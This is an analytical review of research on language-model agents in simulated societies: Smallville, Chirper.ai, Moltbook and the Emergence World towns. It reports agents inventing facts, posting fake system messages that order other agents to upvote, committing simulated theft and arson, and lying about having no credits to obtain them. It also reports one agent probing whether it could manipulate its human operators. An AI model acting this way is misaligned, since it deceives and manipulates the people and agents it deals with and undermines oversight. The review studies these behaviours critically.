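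None of these experiments counted invented facts. The closest evidence comes from models that argued politics with people without playing a character. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. The most persuasive prompt was an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence. A model following it may start to invent facts when it runs out of real ones that support its side, much as a model playing a cardiologist might invent a statistic.

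### When only the manner changes

Other evidence suggests that a persona need not affect factual accuracy. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (Brennan and Cheong, November 2026) describes a testbed of 17 characters that share the same model, tools and memory settings and differ only in their persona prompts. Every character correctly answered the questions that had a verifiable answer, including one about the Great Wall of China, but their tone, humor and framing differed sharply.

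The characters also differed in how much they said. When Brennan and Cheong asked whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only a character specified as an advanced physics student volunteered that the answer changes in ordinary computer arithmetic. When advising on a colleague who takes credit for someone else's work, a skeptical character and an earnest one both recommended a calm conversation, but only the skeptical one advised collecting evidence before involving a manager.

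The result is good evidence that a persona need not make simple factual answers less accurate. It doesn't rule out a moderate error rate on harder questions, because few of the 15 prompts were verifiable questions. Even if each character had a 16 per cent chance of getting a given question wrong, all 17 would answer it correctly about one time in twenty. An easy question is also a weak test of fabrication, because the model can already answer it correctly.

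Brennan and Cheong contrast their result with the effect of training for warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models on friendlier versions of real chatbot answers. The error rate on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11.9 points when users said they were sad. Training on colder versions caused no comparable loss of accuracy, so further training alone did not cause the decline.

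When Ibrahim and colleagues asked for warmth in a system prompt instead of training for it, accuracy still sometimes fell, though less consistently. This weakens the contrast between prompting and training. The largest drops, of up to 14 points, occurred when the user had stated a false belief. Brennan and Cheong's verifiable questions, as they describe them, did not include a false belief, so their characters could be friendly without contradicting anyone. Conversations in a simulated town are more like those in which users stated false beliefs, because other agents constantly state their own beliefs, some of them invented.

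### Error, lie or fiction

A lie, in the usual sense, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to be believed. An agent's nearest equivalent of belief is the content of its memory and plans. If Isabella's memory contains nothing about an announcement, her remark is an error. It would be closer to a lie if her memory contained Sam's statement that he had no such plans, and closer still if her plan for the day were to mislead Tom. Nora's remark about the hygiene inspection falls between an error and a lie. She has a motive for making it and no basis for it, but her memory doesn't contradict it.

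Showing that the model knew better doesn't prove that it lied. The models in Han and colleagues' study could state a character's limits in one conversation and ignore them in another, and failing to apply what one knows is different from intending to deceive. A character can also lie without the model lying, just as a novelist doesn't lie by writing a dishonest shopkeeper. A model can write a lie for Nora as part of a competent performance, although Ines's vote may still depend on that lie.

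Agents have to invent some facts, such as the year Nora opened her shop, which her card leaves out. Inventing the year does no harm as long as she gives the same one the next day.

Smallville's own program relied on this kind of invention. When Isabella made espresso for a customer, the program prompted the language model for the coffee machine's new state and recorded the answer, "brewing coffee". The model made this up just as it made up Sam's announcement, but the machine's state became true in Smallville because the program wrote it into the shared world, where other agents could observe it. Sam's announcement existed only in what Isabella said. A designer could have made it true as well by adding it to Sam's plans, and Tom could then have attended.

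This option is not available for claims about the real world, such as a cardiologist's invented statistic, and it is risky for claims that harm another character. If the program made every accusation true, Nora could close the bakery by saying that it had failed an inspection.

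## Chirper.ai and Moltbook: social networks populated by agents

Smallville's researchers wrote all 25 personas and made them friendly. On two public social networks, Chirper.ai and Moltbook, thousands of strangers write the personas, and the agents run for weeks or months. Neither network was designed as an experiment, so researchers can observe what people do with such agents in practice but cannot control which agents meet.

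### How Chirper.ai works

Chirper.ai opened in 2023 and looks much like X, except that every account is an agent. A person writes a character description, called a backstory, and the agent posts on its own. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, examined 32,000 of these agents. Their backstories averaged 192 tokens (words or pieces of words), and about 4,800 agents had none.

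Each agent has a memory of its past posts and actions. On each turn, it can post, reply, like, dislike, follow, unfollow or search the web. It can also search posts by keyword, list trending posts or find posts that tagged it, so it partly chooses what it reads.

Two models of modest ability by current standards wrote most of the text. *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara, 2026) attributes 48 per cent of it to the open model Nous-Capybara, 34.7 per cent to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.3 per cent to GPT-4. Neither study describes a moderator, and Coppolillo and colleagues found no official account of how the platform selects the posts an agent sees.

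### Toxic replies to toxic posts

Coppolillo and colleagues studied whether agents pick up toxicity from each other. They collected 10.4 million posts and comments by about 75,000 agents on Chirper.ai, kept the roughly 8 million in English, and scored them with Detoxify. They counted the top-scoring tenth as toxic. This rule fixes the overall toxic share in advance, so the results can show where the most toxic texts occur but not how toxic the platform is. A fixed threshold of 0.5 gave the same pattern.

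The researchers could not see what each agent had read. They first assumed that agents read everything posted by the accounts they follow, but this assumption did not predict which posts the agents liked or commented on. They therefore counted an agent as exposed to a post only if it commented on that post. Exposure defined this way is observable, but it depends partly on which posts the agent chooses to comment on.

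Most toxic comments were replies to toxic posts, but a substantial fraction were replies to harmless ones. The more posts an agent had replied to, the more likely it was to have written at least one toxic comment, and after about 150 posts it was almost certain to have done so. The probability was higher for toxic posts than for harmless ones. Coppolillo and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure makes toxic behavior more likely.

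A rising curve is weak evidence for that, because it would appear even if exposure had no effect. Suppose an agent has a fixed 2 per cent chance of being toxic in any comment. The probability that it has been toxic at least once after *n* comments is:

*P = 1 − 0.98ⁿ*

This gives 64 per cent after 50 comments and 95 per cent after 150, even if the agent does not change. The observed curve also rose with the number of harmless posts answered, as this explanation predicts. Only the gap between the curves for toxic and harmless posts needs another explanation.

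Activity also explains much of the other evidence. Across agents, the number of toxic comments correlated about equally with the number of toxic posts answered (0.749) and the number of harmless ones (0.745), because agents that comment a lot have higher counts of all three. The number of toxic posts an agent had answered was enough to predict, with about 87 per cent accuracy, whether it had ever written a toxic comment. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 61 per cent of the time, and the agent's total number of comments might have predicted it nearly as well as the number of toxic posts.

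Coppolillo and colleagues also tried to separate provoked toxicity from spontaneous toxicity with two rates for each agent:

- *influence-driven rate = toxic comments on toxic posts / toxic posts answered*
- *spontaneous rate = toxic comments on harmless posts / all toxic comments*

The two rates had a correlation of −0.81. The researchers infer that some agents mostly react to toxicity while others are toxic unprovoked. However, toxic comments on toxic posts raise the first rate and lower the second, so some of this correlation comes from the formulas. For example, two agents might each comment on ten toxic posts and write four toxic comments on harmless ones. If one agent's comments on the toxic posts include one toxic comment, its rates are 0.1 and 0.8. If the other's include six, its rates are 0.6 and 0.4. The second agent looks less spontaneous, although both wrote the same number of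 unprovoked toxic comments.

The personas explain part of the toxicity, but how much is unclear. Coppolillo and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check whether the agents' backstories asked for toxic content, and found no such instruction for about 68 per cent of the agents that had written toxic comments. The check covered hate speech, suicidal thoughts, conspiracy theories and sexual content, and 61 per cent of the flagged backstories were sexual. It would not have flagged a character who is merely proud and slow to forgive, like Nora, even though a disagreeable persona is enough to raise toxicity. The 68 per cent therefore probably includes many agents whose personas contributed to their toxicity.

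### Contagion or like-minded company

If toxic comments gather under toxic posts, one possible reason is contagion, where a hostile post makes an agent more hostile. Hostile agents may also seek out hostile posts, a form of homophily (the tendency of similar individuals to connect). The subject itself can be responsible too, since an argument about abortion may draw angry posts and comments from agents that never influence each other.

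In an invented example with no contagion, 1,000 agents write 100 comments each. One hundred of the agents have hostile personas and are toxic in 40 per cent of their comments, whether or not the post they are replying to is toxic. The other 900 agents are toxic in 2 per cent of their comments. The hostile agents choose a toxic post to reply to 50 per cent of the time, and the others do so 5 per cent of the time.

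| Agents | Comments on toxic posts | Toxic ones | Comments on harmless posts | Toxic ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile | 5,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| 900 mild | 4,500 | 90 | 85,500 | 1,710 |
| All | 9,500 | 2,090 (22%) | 90,500 | 3,710 (4%) |

Comments on toxic posts are five times as likely to be toxic as comments on harmless posts, but only because of who wrote them. Each group of agents writes toxic comments at the same rate on both kinds of post, so comparing each agent's comments on toxic posts with its own comments on harmless posts would reveal this. Chirper.ai's data would allow this comparison if the researchers divided an agent's toxic comments on harmless posts by the number of harmless posts it had answered, instead of by its total number of toxic comments. Even then, the subject of the post could cause a difference between the two rates.

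Hashemi and Macy used timing to separate homophily from social influence. When an agent on Chirper.ai followed another, their posts were already 1.91 times as similar in meaning as the posts of unconnected agents, which is evidence of homophily. The similarity between connected agents then grew sixfold over a year, including among agents without a backstory, while the posts of agents with backstories moved away from those backstories. Hashemi and Macy describe this as consistent with social influence.

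Other explanations are also possible. Agents can unfollow each other, so the pairs that stay connected for a year may be the ones that were getting along. All agents may also have moved in the same direction, for example because the platform changed its models. Ruling this out would require tracking, over the same months, pairs that never followed each other. Hashemi and Macy acknowledge that their study is descriptive and cannot establish causes. This part of it also measured what agents wrote about, not how toxic they were.

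### Toxic agents compared with toxic people

Hashemi and Macy scored about 7 million posts for toxicity with Perspective and counted those above 0.5 as toxic. Thirty-one per cent of the agents had written at least one toxic post. As on Twitter, most toxic posts came from moderately toxic agents rather than a few extreme ones. Humans were a favorite target, but only 91 agents used the most alarming hashtag, #KillAllHumans, compared with 1,833 that used #AIRights.

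The agents differed most clearly from people in who followed whom. Hashemi and Macy measured this with the assortativity coefficient, which is 0 when agents follow each other regardless of toxicity and 1 when toxic agents follow only toxic agents and non-toxic agents follow only non-toxic ones.

| Who counts as toxic | Chirper.ai | Twitter, news | Twitter, midterm elections |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one toxic post | 0.064 | 0.150 | 0.125 |
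| At least four toxic posts | 0.100 | 0.228 | 0.200 |

Toxic agents were therefore less separated from the rest than toxic people are. Even this small separation is uncertain, because two other measures suggested the opposite. With the threshold at four posts, follows between toxic and non-toxic agents were 1.66 times as common as expected by chance, while follows within each group were 0.76 times as common as expected.

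This is some evidence against the explanation that toxic comments appear under toxic posts because like-minded agents associate with each other. It is not decisive, because agents can also find posts by searching or through the trending list, and the audit by Coppolillo and colleagues found that follows did little to predict which posts an agent would reply to.

About 80 per cent of toxic agents received slightly more likes, views and comments on their harmless posts than on their toxic ones. The other 20 per cent received far more on their toxic posts.

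### A simulator in which agents cannot choose their company

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* removed the agents' choice of what to read. Its 30 agents ran on a version of the open model SOLAR-10B without the usual safety restrictions. Their personas combined demographic details from a US survey with personality scores from Reddit users, and their prompt included an instruction to adjust their use of toxic language to the situation and the character. On each turn, an agent either posted about an assigned subject or commented on a post that the program picked at random, favoring recent ones. Agents could not follow, like or search.

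The toxicity of comments still correlated with that of the texts they answered (0.39). Hostile agents gathering around hostile posts can't explain this correlation, but the subject a comment shares with its post may explain part of it.

The researchers then put the five most toxic agents in a feed with the least toxic one. All six, including the least toxic, became more toxic than they had been in the full group. The model and the personas were the same and the agents had no memory of earlier turns, so the likely cause is the other agents in the feed. The experiment was a single run with only six agents, but it is better evidence of contagion than anything from Chirper.ai.

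This contagion is limited, though. Without memory, an agent could react only to the text in front of it, so what it had read earlier could not have affected the posts it wrote to start new threads. If the mild agent had gone back to the larger group, it would presumably have become mild again at once.

The simulator's main purpose was to test moderation. Each run was paired with another that used the same random settings but sent agents a message after they wrote something toxic. In one example, a moderated agent softened its reply, and a second agent, which had received no message, then softened its own answer. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so the change in the first agent's reply caused the change in the second's.

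Messages had little effect overall. A standard warning lowered total toxicity by an average of about 2 per cent over five runs, and a message written for each agent lowered it by about 8 per cent. Banning agents after their second toxic text lowered the total by 53 per cent, but it also removed 45 per cent of all posts and comments. Those that remained were on average only about 15 per cent less toxic.

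### Reminding agents to consider harm

Hashemi and Macy tested a simpler remedy, which they call Chain of Social Thought, on Chirper.ai. They asked each of 500 agents that had posted toxic content whether it would share one of its toxic posts again. Half first received an extra instruction to consider how the post could affect other people's emotions. These agents were 43 per cent less willing to share the post.

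The researchers point out that they measured stated intentions, not behavior, and the two can differ in role-play. The extra instruction also hints at the desired answer, since there would be little reason to mention other people's emotions if sharing the post were fine. In the moderation simulator, which measured what agents went on to write, even personal messages achieved only about 8 per cent. The models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison, but the 43 per cent is probably a poor guide to how much toxicity such a reminder would prevent.

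### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and resembles Reddit, with communities called "submolts", comment threads and votes. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers to connect a language model to messaging apps and other tools. The owner chooses the model and describes the agent's beliefs and personality in a file called SOUL.md. Other files hold the agent's routine and memory. Only 1.5 per cent of agents name their model in their public profiles, and 89 per cent of those name Claude.

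In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from Moltbook's first 40 days. They also recovered old versions of the instructions the site gives its agents. Each agent downloads a checklist from the site, every 30 minutes from early February on, and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting. Agents can also vote, follow others and open new communities.

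Moltbook limited how often agents could comment, made them solve a puzzle before their posts became visible, and told them not to promote cryptocurrency in the main community. When the site limited new agents to 3 posts and 20 comments on their first day, their average activity that day fell by 88 per cent. But these rules mostly concerned volume and spam. The site relied largely on agents to vote down abuse and manipulation, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that this did not work.

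### How much of Moltbook is toxic or manipulative

Two large studies sorted Moltbook's content using nearly the same definitions. Zerhoudi and colleagues started with 44,376 posts that two people had labelled, then gave each of about 2.5 million other posts and comments the label of the labelled posts closest to it in meaning. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days.

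| Label | Zerhoudi and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless or merely provocative | 72.4% | 81.7% |
| Toxic: insults, harassment, hate | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Manipulative: false authority, fear, flattery, demands for obedience | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Malicious: scams, theft of passwords, harmful instructions | 7.2% | 1.5% |

The toxic shares are similar despite the different methods, so they are fairly credible. The malicious shares differ almost fivefold. Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and later weeks, when there was more spam, but their method may also have confused a text's subject with its intent. It labelled 48 per cent of texts about economics malicious, perhaps because an ordinary offer of tokens is close in meaning to a scam. At 10a Labs, a security expert checked the posts that the model had flagged as malicious, so its lower figure is probably more reliable.

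The manipulative share is the least certain. Both studies put hostility to humans in this category, although an agent that openly says it hates humans isn't necessarily deceiving or pressuring anyone. 10a Labs warns that the category may be too broad, and its reviewers disagreed with the model about this label more than any other.

Some of the manipulation targeted other agents. 10a Labs found posts with fake system messages that ordered the reader to upvote, and others that offered free access to Claude through a server whose owner could have read everything the agent sent. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) found that about 17 per cent of responses to such attacks treated them as philosophical questions, 7.5 per cent warned against them or reported them, and 4.9 per cent went along with them. These figures do not measure how many agents carried out the instructions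 outside the conversation.

Other measurements make Moltbook look much calmer. In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) classified two-thirds of the posts from the first 12 days as neutral. Anger was the main emotion in only 63 posts, or 0.03 per cent. This is compatible with a toxic share of 3 per cent, because a classifier that picks one main emotion can label a calmly worded insult neutral. Zhang and colleagues counted 13,644 posts in favor of humans and 646 against, though they relied on keywords, which detect irony poorly.

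Ten of the 30,528 accounts produced 20.5 per cent of the content that Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious, and one of the ten mostly repeated nearly identical text. Only 0.3 per cent of all content was political, but 36 per cent of the political content was toxic.

### Votes that punish nobody

Posts on Moltbook received 3.2 million upvotes and 19,340 downvotes, so downvotes were about 0.6 per cent of the total, compared with typically 10 to 20 per cent on Reddit. The 6.7 million comments received 1,084 downvotes. The ten most harmful accounts collected 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

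Few agents voted on comments at all, so their votes do not show that they approved of the abuse. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the low voting to the checklist, which had no step for voting until about 1 March, although the site's general guidance recommended it. A new version then added an instruction for agents to upvote whatever they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent.

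Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that Moltbook rewarded attacks. Posts that tried to manipulate or exploit other agents averaged a score of 309, compared with 51 for normal posts. The 309 average is misleading because the four highest-scoring posts on the site had about 2.8 million points between them. The study found 15,915 attacks, so these four posts must have contributed at least 174 of the 309 points.

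The scores are also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues report a post with 730,718 points, whereas the highest upvote count in the later and larger collection by Zerhoudi and colleagues was 7,858. An early post described a flaw in the voting system and included code that sent 50 votes at once. Someone may have inflated the early scores, and the site may later have corrected them.

### Whether toxic comments follow toxic posts

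Zerhoudi and colleagues also compared each comment's label with that of the post it answered. Only 29.8 per cent of toxic comments were under toxic posts, while 61 per cent of safe comments were under safe posts. They conclude that toxicity comes mainly from the commenters and is not a response to the post.

That comparison leaves out how rare toxic posts are. If comments landed on posts at random, the match for each label would be roughly equal to its share of the content:

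| Label | Share of all content | Comments that match the post | Match relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39.2% | 61.0% | 1.6 times |
| Provocative | 33.3% | 59.2% | 1.8 times |
| Toxic | 3.1% | 29.8% | 9.6 times |
| Manipulative | 17.3% | 38.9% | 2.2 times |
| Malicious | 7.2% | 19.9% | 2.8 times |

By this measure, toxic comments depend on the post more than any other kind of comment does. The ratio is approximate, because toxic posts may attract more comments than others. Still, seven in ten toxic comments answered non-toxic posts, so most of the toxicity can't be direct imitation of the post.

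As with Chirper.ai, the match on Moltbook has several possible explanations. Contagion could produce it, but so could hostile agents that prefer hostile threads, or political subjects that attract insults from everyone. The labelling method may also contribute, since a comment that repeats a post's words will be close to it in meaning and tend to get the same label.

### People behind the accounts

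All of this assumes that agents wrote the posts, which is the most disputed point about Moltbook. An owner can write an anti-human persona, tell an agent to publish a particular text, or post with an ordinary script instead of a model. Each post would look like an agent's work. 10a Labs cites one estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence, and an argument that human direction explains the talk of consciousness, religion and hostility to humans.

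In the clearest case, on 31 January 2026, two accounts, probably run by the same person, published 5,295 copies of a slogan that ended "No more humans", including 4,999 in a single minute. The same accounts published another 1,884 posts with hidden instructions to upvote and follow. Together these equal about 17 per cent of all the posts that 10a Labs classified as harmful. The slogan came from a spam campaign, though a reader might have taken it for a sign of a machine uprising.

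Zhang and colleagues found that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. This suggests that people were prompting many of the agents, though it could also mean that people turn their computers off at night. The researchers also found shared name patterns, synchronized activity or duplicate posts in 13.7 per cent of the accounts. In the largest operation, 136 account names published the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times.

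Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that there were no bot farms. Moltbook asks owners to verify their agents through an account on X, and nearly all of the 106,916 X accounts controlled just one agent. But the typical account had no followers, and 71 per cent had neither a picture nor a biography. One person could have opened many such accounts, so the evidence from duplicate posts and timing is more convincing.

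The speed of posting on Moltbook rules out people typing by hand but doesn't show that a language model wrote the posts. Among the 100 most active accounts, a quarter of the gaps between actions were shorter than a second. One account performed 58,995 actions with a typical gap of 0.012 seconds, much too fast for a model to read a post and compose a reply, so some of the most active "agents" may have been simple scripts.

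Changes to the site's instructions provide better evidence that many accounts were real agents. Around 1 March, the site added a rule to its checklist against posting just because some time had passed. Posts per day fell by 48 per cent. A sentence in a text file would not normally affect spam scripts, and people posting by hand would probably not have read it. However, Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change, and the new checklist also differed in other ways.

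10a Labs argues that authorship doesn't matter for security, because a malicious instruction is equally dangerous to the agents that read it whoever wrote it. That is reasonable, but to explain why an agent behaves badly, researchers would need to see its persona, and most SOUL.md files stay on their owners' computers. Public profiles are a poor substitute, since most describe some kind of AI assistant and 97.9 per cent of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. Nobody can therefore tell from a hostile Moltbook post alone whether it came from a hostile persona, a person, a script or the model itself. An experiment discussed later partly avoids this problem by running Moltbook personas on several different models.

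### Interaction without influence

Even if agents wrote most of the posts, they may have had little effect on each other. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether taking part in Moltbook changed what agents wrote about. They found that individual agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they talked to, a pattern the paper calls "interaction without influence". The platform's average content stabilized within days, but individual posts remained very different from each other, so the agents did not converge on a shared way of writing.

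The structure of the conversations makes this result plausible. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never commented in their own threads, and that in 85.6 per cent of threads no comment received a reply. Among pairs of agents in which one replied to the other, only 3.3 per cent had replies in both directions. An agent that never returns to its post may never see the insults below it. The researchers also classified just 0.01 per cent of replies as disagreement, far below the toxic share, so the insults were seldom part of an argument.

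Studies disagree about whether agents influenced one another. Brach and colleagues cite earlier work in which Moltbook agents drifted from their assigned roles towards the kinds of posts that earned upvotes. On Chirper.ai, connected agents became much more alike over a year, but they were not compared with unconnected agents. Moltbook was only weeks old when Li and colleagues studied it, so slow changes may not have had time to appear.

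The researchers measured the meaning of posts, not their tone, so their result is also compatible with toxicity spreading briefly between agents. An agent could answer an insult with an insult, as the mild agent in the simulator seems to have done, and then write its next post as it normally would. That would explain how toxic comments could cluster under toxic posts while the agents themselves stayed the same.

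An insult can have a longer effect only if the agent remembers it, and the studies disagree on whether Moltbook agents can. Li and colleagues list memory as one of the platform's features, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues describe agents with no lasting memory between sessions. OpenClaw provides a memory file, but whether an agent records a Moltbook quarrel there may depend on how its owner set it up.

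## Emergence World: five towns left to run for fifteen days

Akkil and colleagues published Emergence World's character cards, the rest of the prompt, the rules and the logs, so anyone can compare the agents' behavior with their prompts. On Moltbook, by contrast, most personas are kept on their owners' computers.

The simulation is a town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a town hall and a police station. Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran five copies of it for 15 days in spring 2026. Every copy had the same map, tools, written rules, starting resources and ten characters. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini each drove all ten agents in one town. In the fifth, the mixed town, each of the four models drove some of the agents.

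### Energy, credits and votes

Each agent loses energy constantly and dies when it runs out. Recharging costs credits. Every agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting recent work at a regular meeting, where the agents vote on who deserves a grant. Agents can also give each other credits or steal them. On every turn, the prompt includes the agent's own energy level and credit balance.

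It also lists the agent's relationships, under headings such as "Close Bonds" and "Tensions". A tension can stay there for days, whereas in Smallville a quarrel returned to the prompt only if it scored well against the agent's other memories.

At the town hall, agents can propose new rules, new tools, and the creation or removal of an agent. A proposal passes when 70 per cent of all agents support it. The proposer is counted as voting yes, so in a full town six more votes are enough.

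### Five outcomes

| Town | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favor |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favor |
| Grok | None; all died within about four days | 183 | Few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | None; all died within seven days | 2 | Proposals, but no votes |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | More voting than in any other town, with frequent dissent |

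The crime figures come from a company post by Akkil and colleagues and cover successful punches, thefts and arsons. Gemini's total is the largest mainly because its agents stayed alive. Both violent towns averaged about 46 crimes a day, but the average covers 15 days for the Gemini town and about four for the Grok town.

Akkil and colleagues consider approval above 85 per cent a sign of rubber-stamping, and the Claude town's rate was 98 per cent. The voting rule accounts for some of this. A proposal passed automatically at the sixth yes, so three agents might never have had to take a position, and the town averaged only 5.7 votes per proposal. Still, opponents could have voted early, and very few did. In the Gemini town, voters rejected 27 per cent of 26 proposals, according to Gizmodo.

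Hyland-Wood and colleagues read the released logs and concluded that the deaths in Emergence World came from lost energy, so crime probably did not kill the Grok agents. Some agents still had credits when they died, so they could have paid to recharge. The GPT-5-mini agents died out with almost no violence, which shows that neglect was enough to kill a whole group. At least one agent was instead voted out: Mira, the town's behavior analyst, who cast the deciding vote herself. In her diary she called it "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

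In the mixed town, the running total of crimes rose quickly and then levelled off. The paper suggests that the agents may have begun to restrain themselves, but the company's post gives the simpler explanation that seven of the ten agents had died.

### Whether the agents needed time to turn violent

Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the makers' view that the agents committed crimes because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. The timing supports this explanation in only some of the towns. Besides counting crimes, Akkil and colleagues had a language model screen every logged action for violations and published its daily totals. These totals are inflated, but they show when the violations began.

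In the Grok town, the screening model flagged 51 actions on the first day and between 71 and 100 on each of the next four. The agents were violent almost from the start and did not become much more violent after that. In the Gemini town, the daily average rose from about 36 flagged actions in the first week to 77 afterwards. This looks like a real increase, although some of it may come from agents talking about earlier crimes, which the model also flagged.

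Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that crime in these towns brought the criminals nothing of value, although according to the article's headline the agents turned to crime to survive. Theft could in principle have helped them survive, because according to its description a thief could gain up to ten credits. But stolen credits didn't help an agent that forgot to recharge.

### What the prompts asked for

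The paper calls one of the ten roles a "conflict mediator", but the role's card describes nearly the opposite. The character, named Anchor, is told to "manufacture productive conflict", treat complacency as the enemy, and use town hall proposals, billboard posts, "physical confrontations" and credits to create real stakes.

Three other cards also come close to asking for misconduct:

- Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, should take what it can and use secrets as leverage. The card's advice on information is to "trade it, expose it, or weaponize it".
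- Flora, the resource strategist, should make inaction expensive and use its own resources to win loyalty or destabilize rivals.
- Mira should set up trust tests, spread "strategic information" and learn to engineer the behavior of other agents.

The shared part of the prompt adds a reason for violence. It tells every agent that its influence is declining and that getting proposals accepted, writing, or asserting "social dominance" through physical acts can restore it. The listed acts are punching, intimidating, kissing, flirting and hugging. The next sentence says that physical violence is criminal. When the paper quotes this passage again, as evidence that the prompt prohibited violence, it omits the list of physical acts.

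Hyland-Wood and colleagues found that influence had no effect in the original towns. The agents could not know this, and a reward that exists only in the prompt may still change what a model does.

The tool descriptions are similarly mixed. The theft tool's description calls theft a criminal act and explains that the thief will automatically run home to hide. Arson is described as an "extreme criminal act", to be used only by a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". A model playing a character could interpret that wording as a ban on arson or as an instruction for when to commit it. Akkil and colleagues say they included these tools to create genuine moral dilemmas.

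Some of the behavior that observers attributed to the models was already written in the agents' persona cards. Kotaku mocked Grok for an opening plan to "manufacture public conflict", which is the instruction on Anchor's card with one word changed. In its post, the company presents it as a surprise that Mira began testing whether her billboard posts could manipulate the human operators. Her card included an instruction to run experiments on agents' behavior, and she extended them to people.

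### Retaliation in the Grok town

In the published log of the first violence in the Grok town, the agents seem to be acting out these cards. Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start. Anchor hit back in the same minute and spoke of punching out "complacency". About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor over "stagnant pitches" and tax evasion, then stole its credits. Anchor demanded double the amount back and threatened Flora with a "conflict bounty". By the end of the day, five agents had committed violations, and similar chains of punches, threats and thefts continued for the rest of the run.

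All three characters have cards that lean towards misconduct, and their threats use words from those cards. But the cards explain the first blow better than the later ones. Once Anchor had been punched, it had a grievance as well as a role, and the list of tensions in its prompt could preserve that grievance. In the prison study, by contrast, the prisoner's personality had little effect on how the guard behaved. The Grok agents had more opportunity to retaliate, since they had more than ten messages each and could act as well as talk.

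Hyland-Wood and colleagues' November 2026 re-implementation of the town used only Grok agents. In one of their studies, Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes (90 per cent).

### The same cards without a violent act

The Claude town had the same Anchor and Flora characters and the same arson tool, but no agent physically attacked another in 15 days. Its agents pursued their goals through legislation. On the first day, Flora proposed an "Inaction Tax" to take credits from stagnant agents, and Anchor proposed requiring all public research claims to be testable. Both measures passed. In the Grok town, Flora was angry about the same stagnation but used threats and theft.

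This comparison rules out the simplest version of the objection, that the prompts made the violence inevitable. The cards offered lawful and unlawful ways to do each job, and Claude's agents chose the lawful ones. GPT-5-mini's agents committed only two crimes, but that is weaker evidence of restraint because they hardly did anything.

The Claude town doesn't show that the cards were harmless either, because an instruction to be confrontational might have no effect on one model and a large effect on another. The researchers did not run a Grok town with neutral characters, which they would have needed to find out how many of Grok's 183 crimes depended on the cards.

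They argue that crime followed the model and not the role, and their example is Kade, the risk researcher. Crimes made up 3.6 per cent of Kade's actions in the Grok town and 0.07 per cent when Claude played the character in the mixed town. But their own figures for the mixed town also show large differences between characters that shared a model:

| Gemini agent in the mixed town | Violence | Thefts | Arsons | Share of its actions |
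|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora | 77 | 9 | 28 | 7.8% |
| Mira | 66 | 11 | 25 | 3.1% |
| Anchor | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.6% |

Flora's rate was 13 times Anchor's. The two had different cards, enemies and histories in the town, so the gap cannot be attributed to the cards alone. Anchor has the most openly aggressive card, which would suggest the opposite result. That card produced most of the crime in the re-implementation but only about 1 per cent of it here, so its effect evidently depends on the model and the other agents.

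### Lies about having no credits

The Claude town had no crimes but more confirmed deception than any other town. Akkil and colleagues audited the deception flags against the simulation's records, with these results:

| Town | Confirmed | Refuted | Impossible to check | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
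| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other 11 flags in the Claude town concerned announced experiments, in which agents spread false claims to see whether the population would notice. In one, Anvil asked Spark to publish a false claim on a blog or the billboard. Akkil and colleagues leave open whether an announced experiment counts as deception. The experiments were at least in character, since several agents' cards call for social experiments and the town had passed a law in favor of testing claims.

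In 32 of the 39 confirmed cases across all towns, an agent falsely claimed to be out of credits. It would tell others that it was about to shut down and needed a credit, when it still had some according to the ledger. In the Grok town, Mira did this while holding about 15 credits.

These cases are better evidence of lying than the inventions in Smallville. The agent's prompt displayed its true balance, and the false claim could bring it credits. The claim worked by misleading the other agent about its need, so it meets the definitions of both manipulation and fabrication. Other confirmed cases are less clear. Genome, the town's scientist, announced "1 CC sent" (CC means ComputeCredits) two seconds after the transfer had failed. The statement was false, but Genome may not have registered the failure.

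The count of 18 cases exaggerates how often the Claude agents lied, because the audit counted a plea sent to five agents as five cases. The 29 flags came from only about six episodes. The Claude town also had ten living agents for the whole run. Its 18 cases in 15 days and Grok's 4 in about four days both come to roughly one a day.

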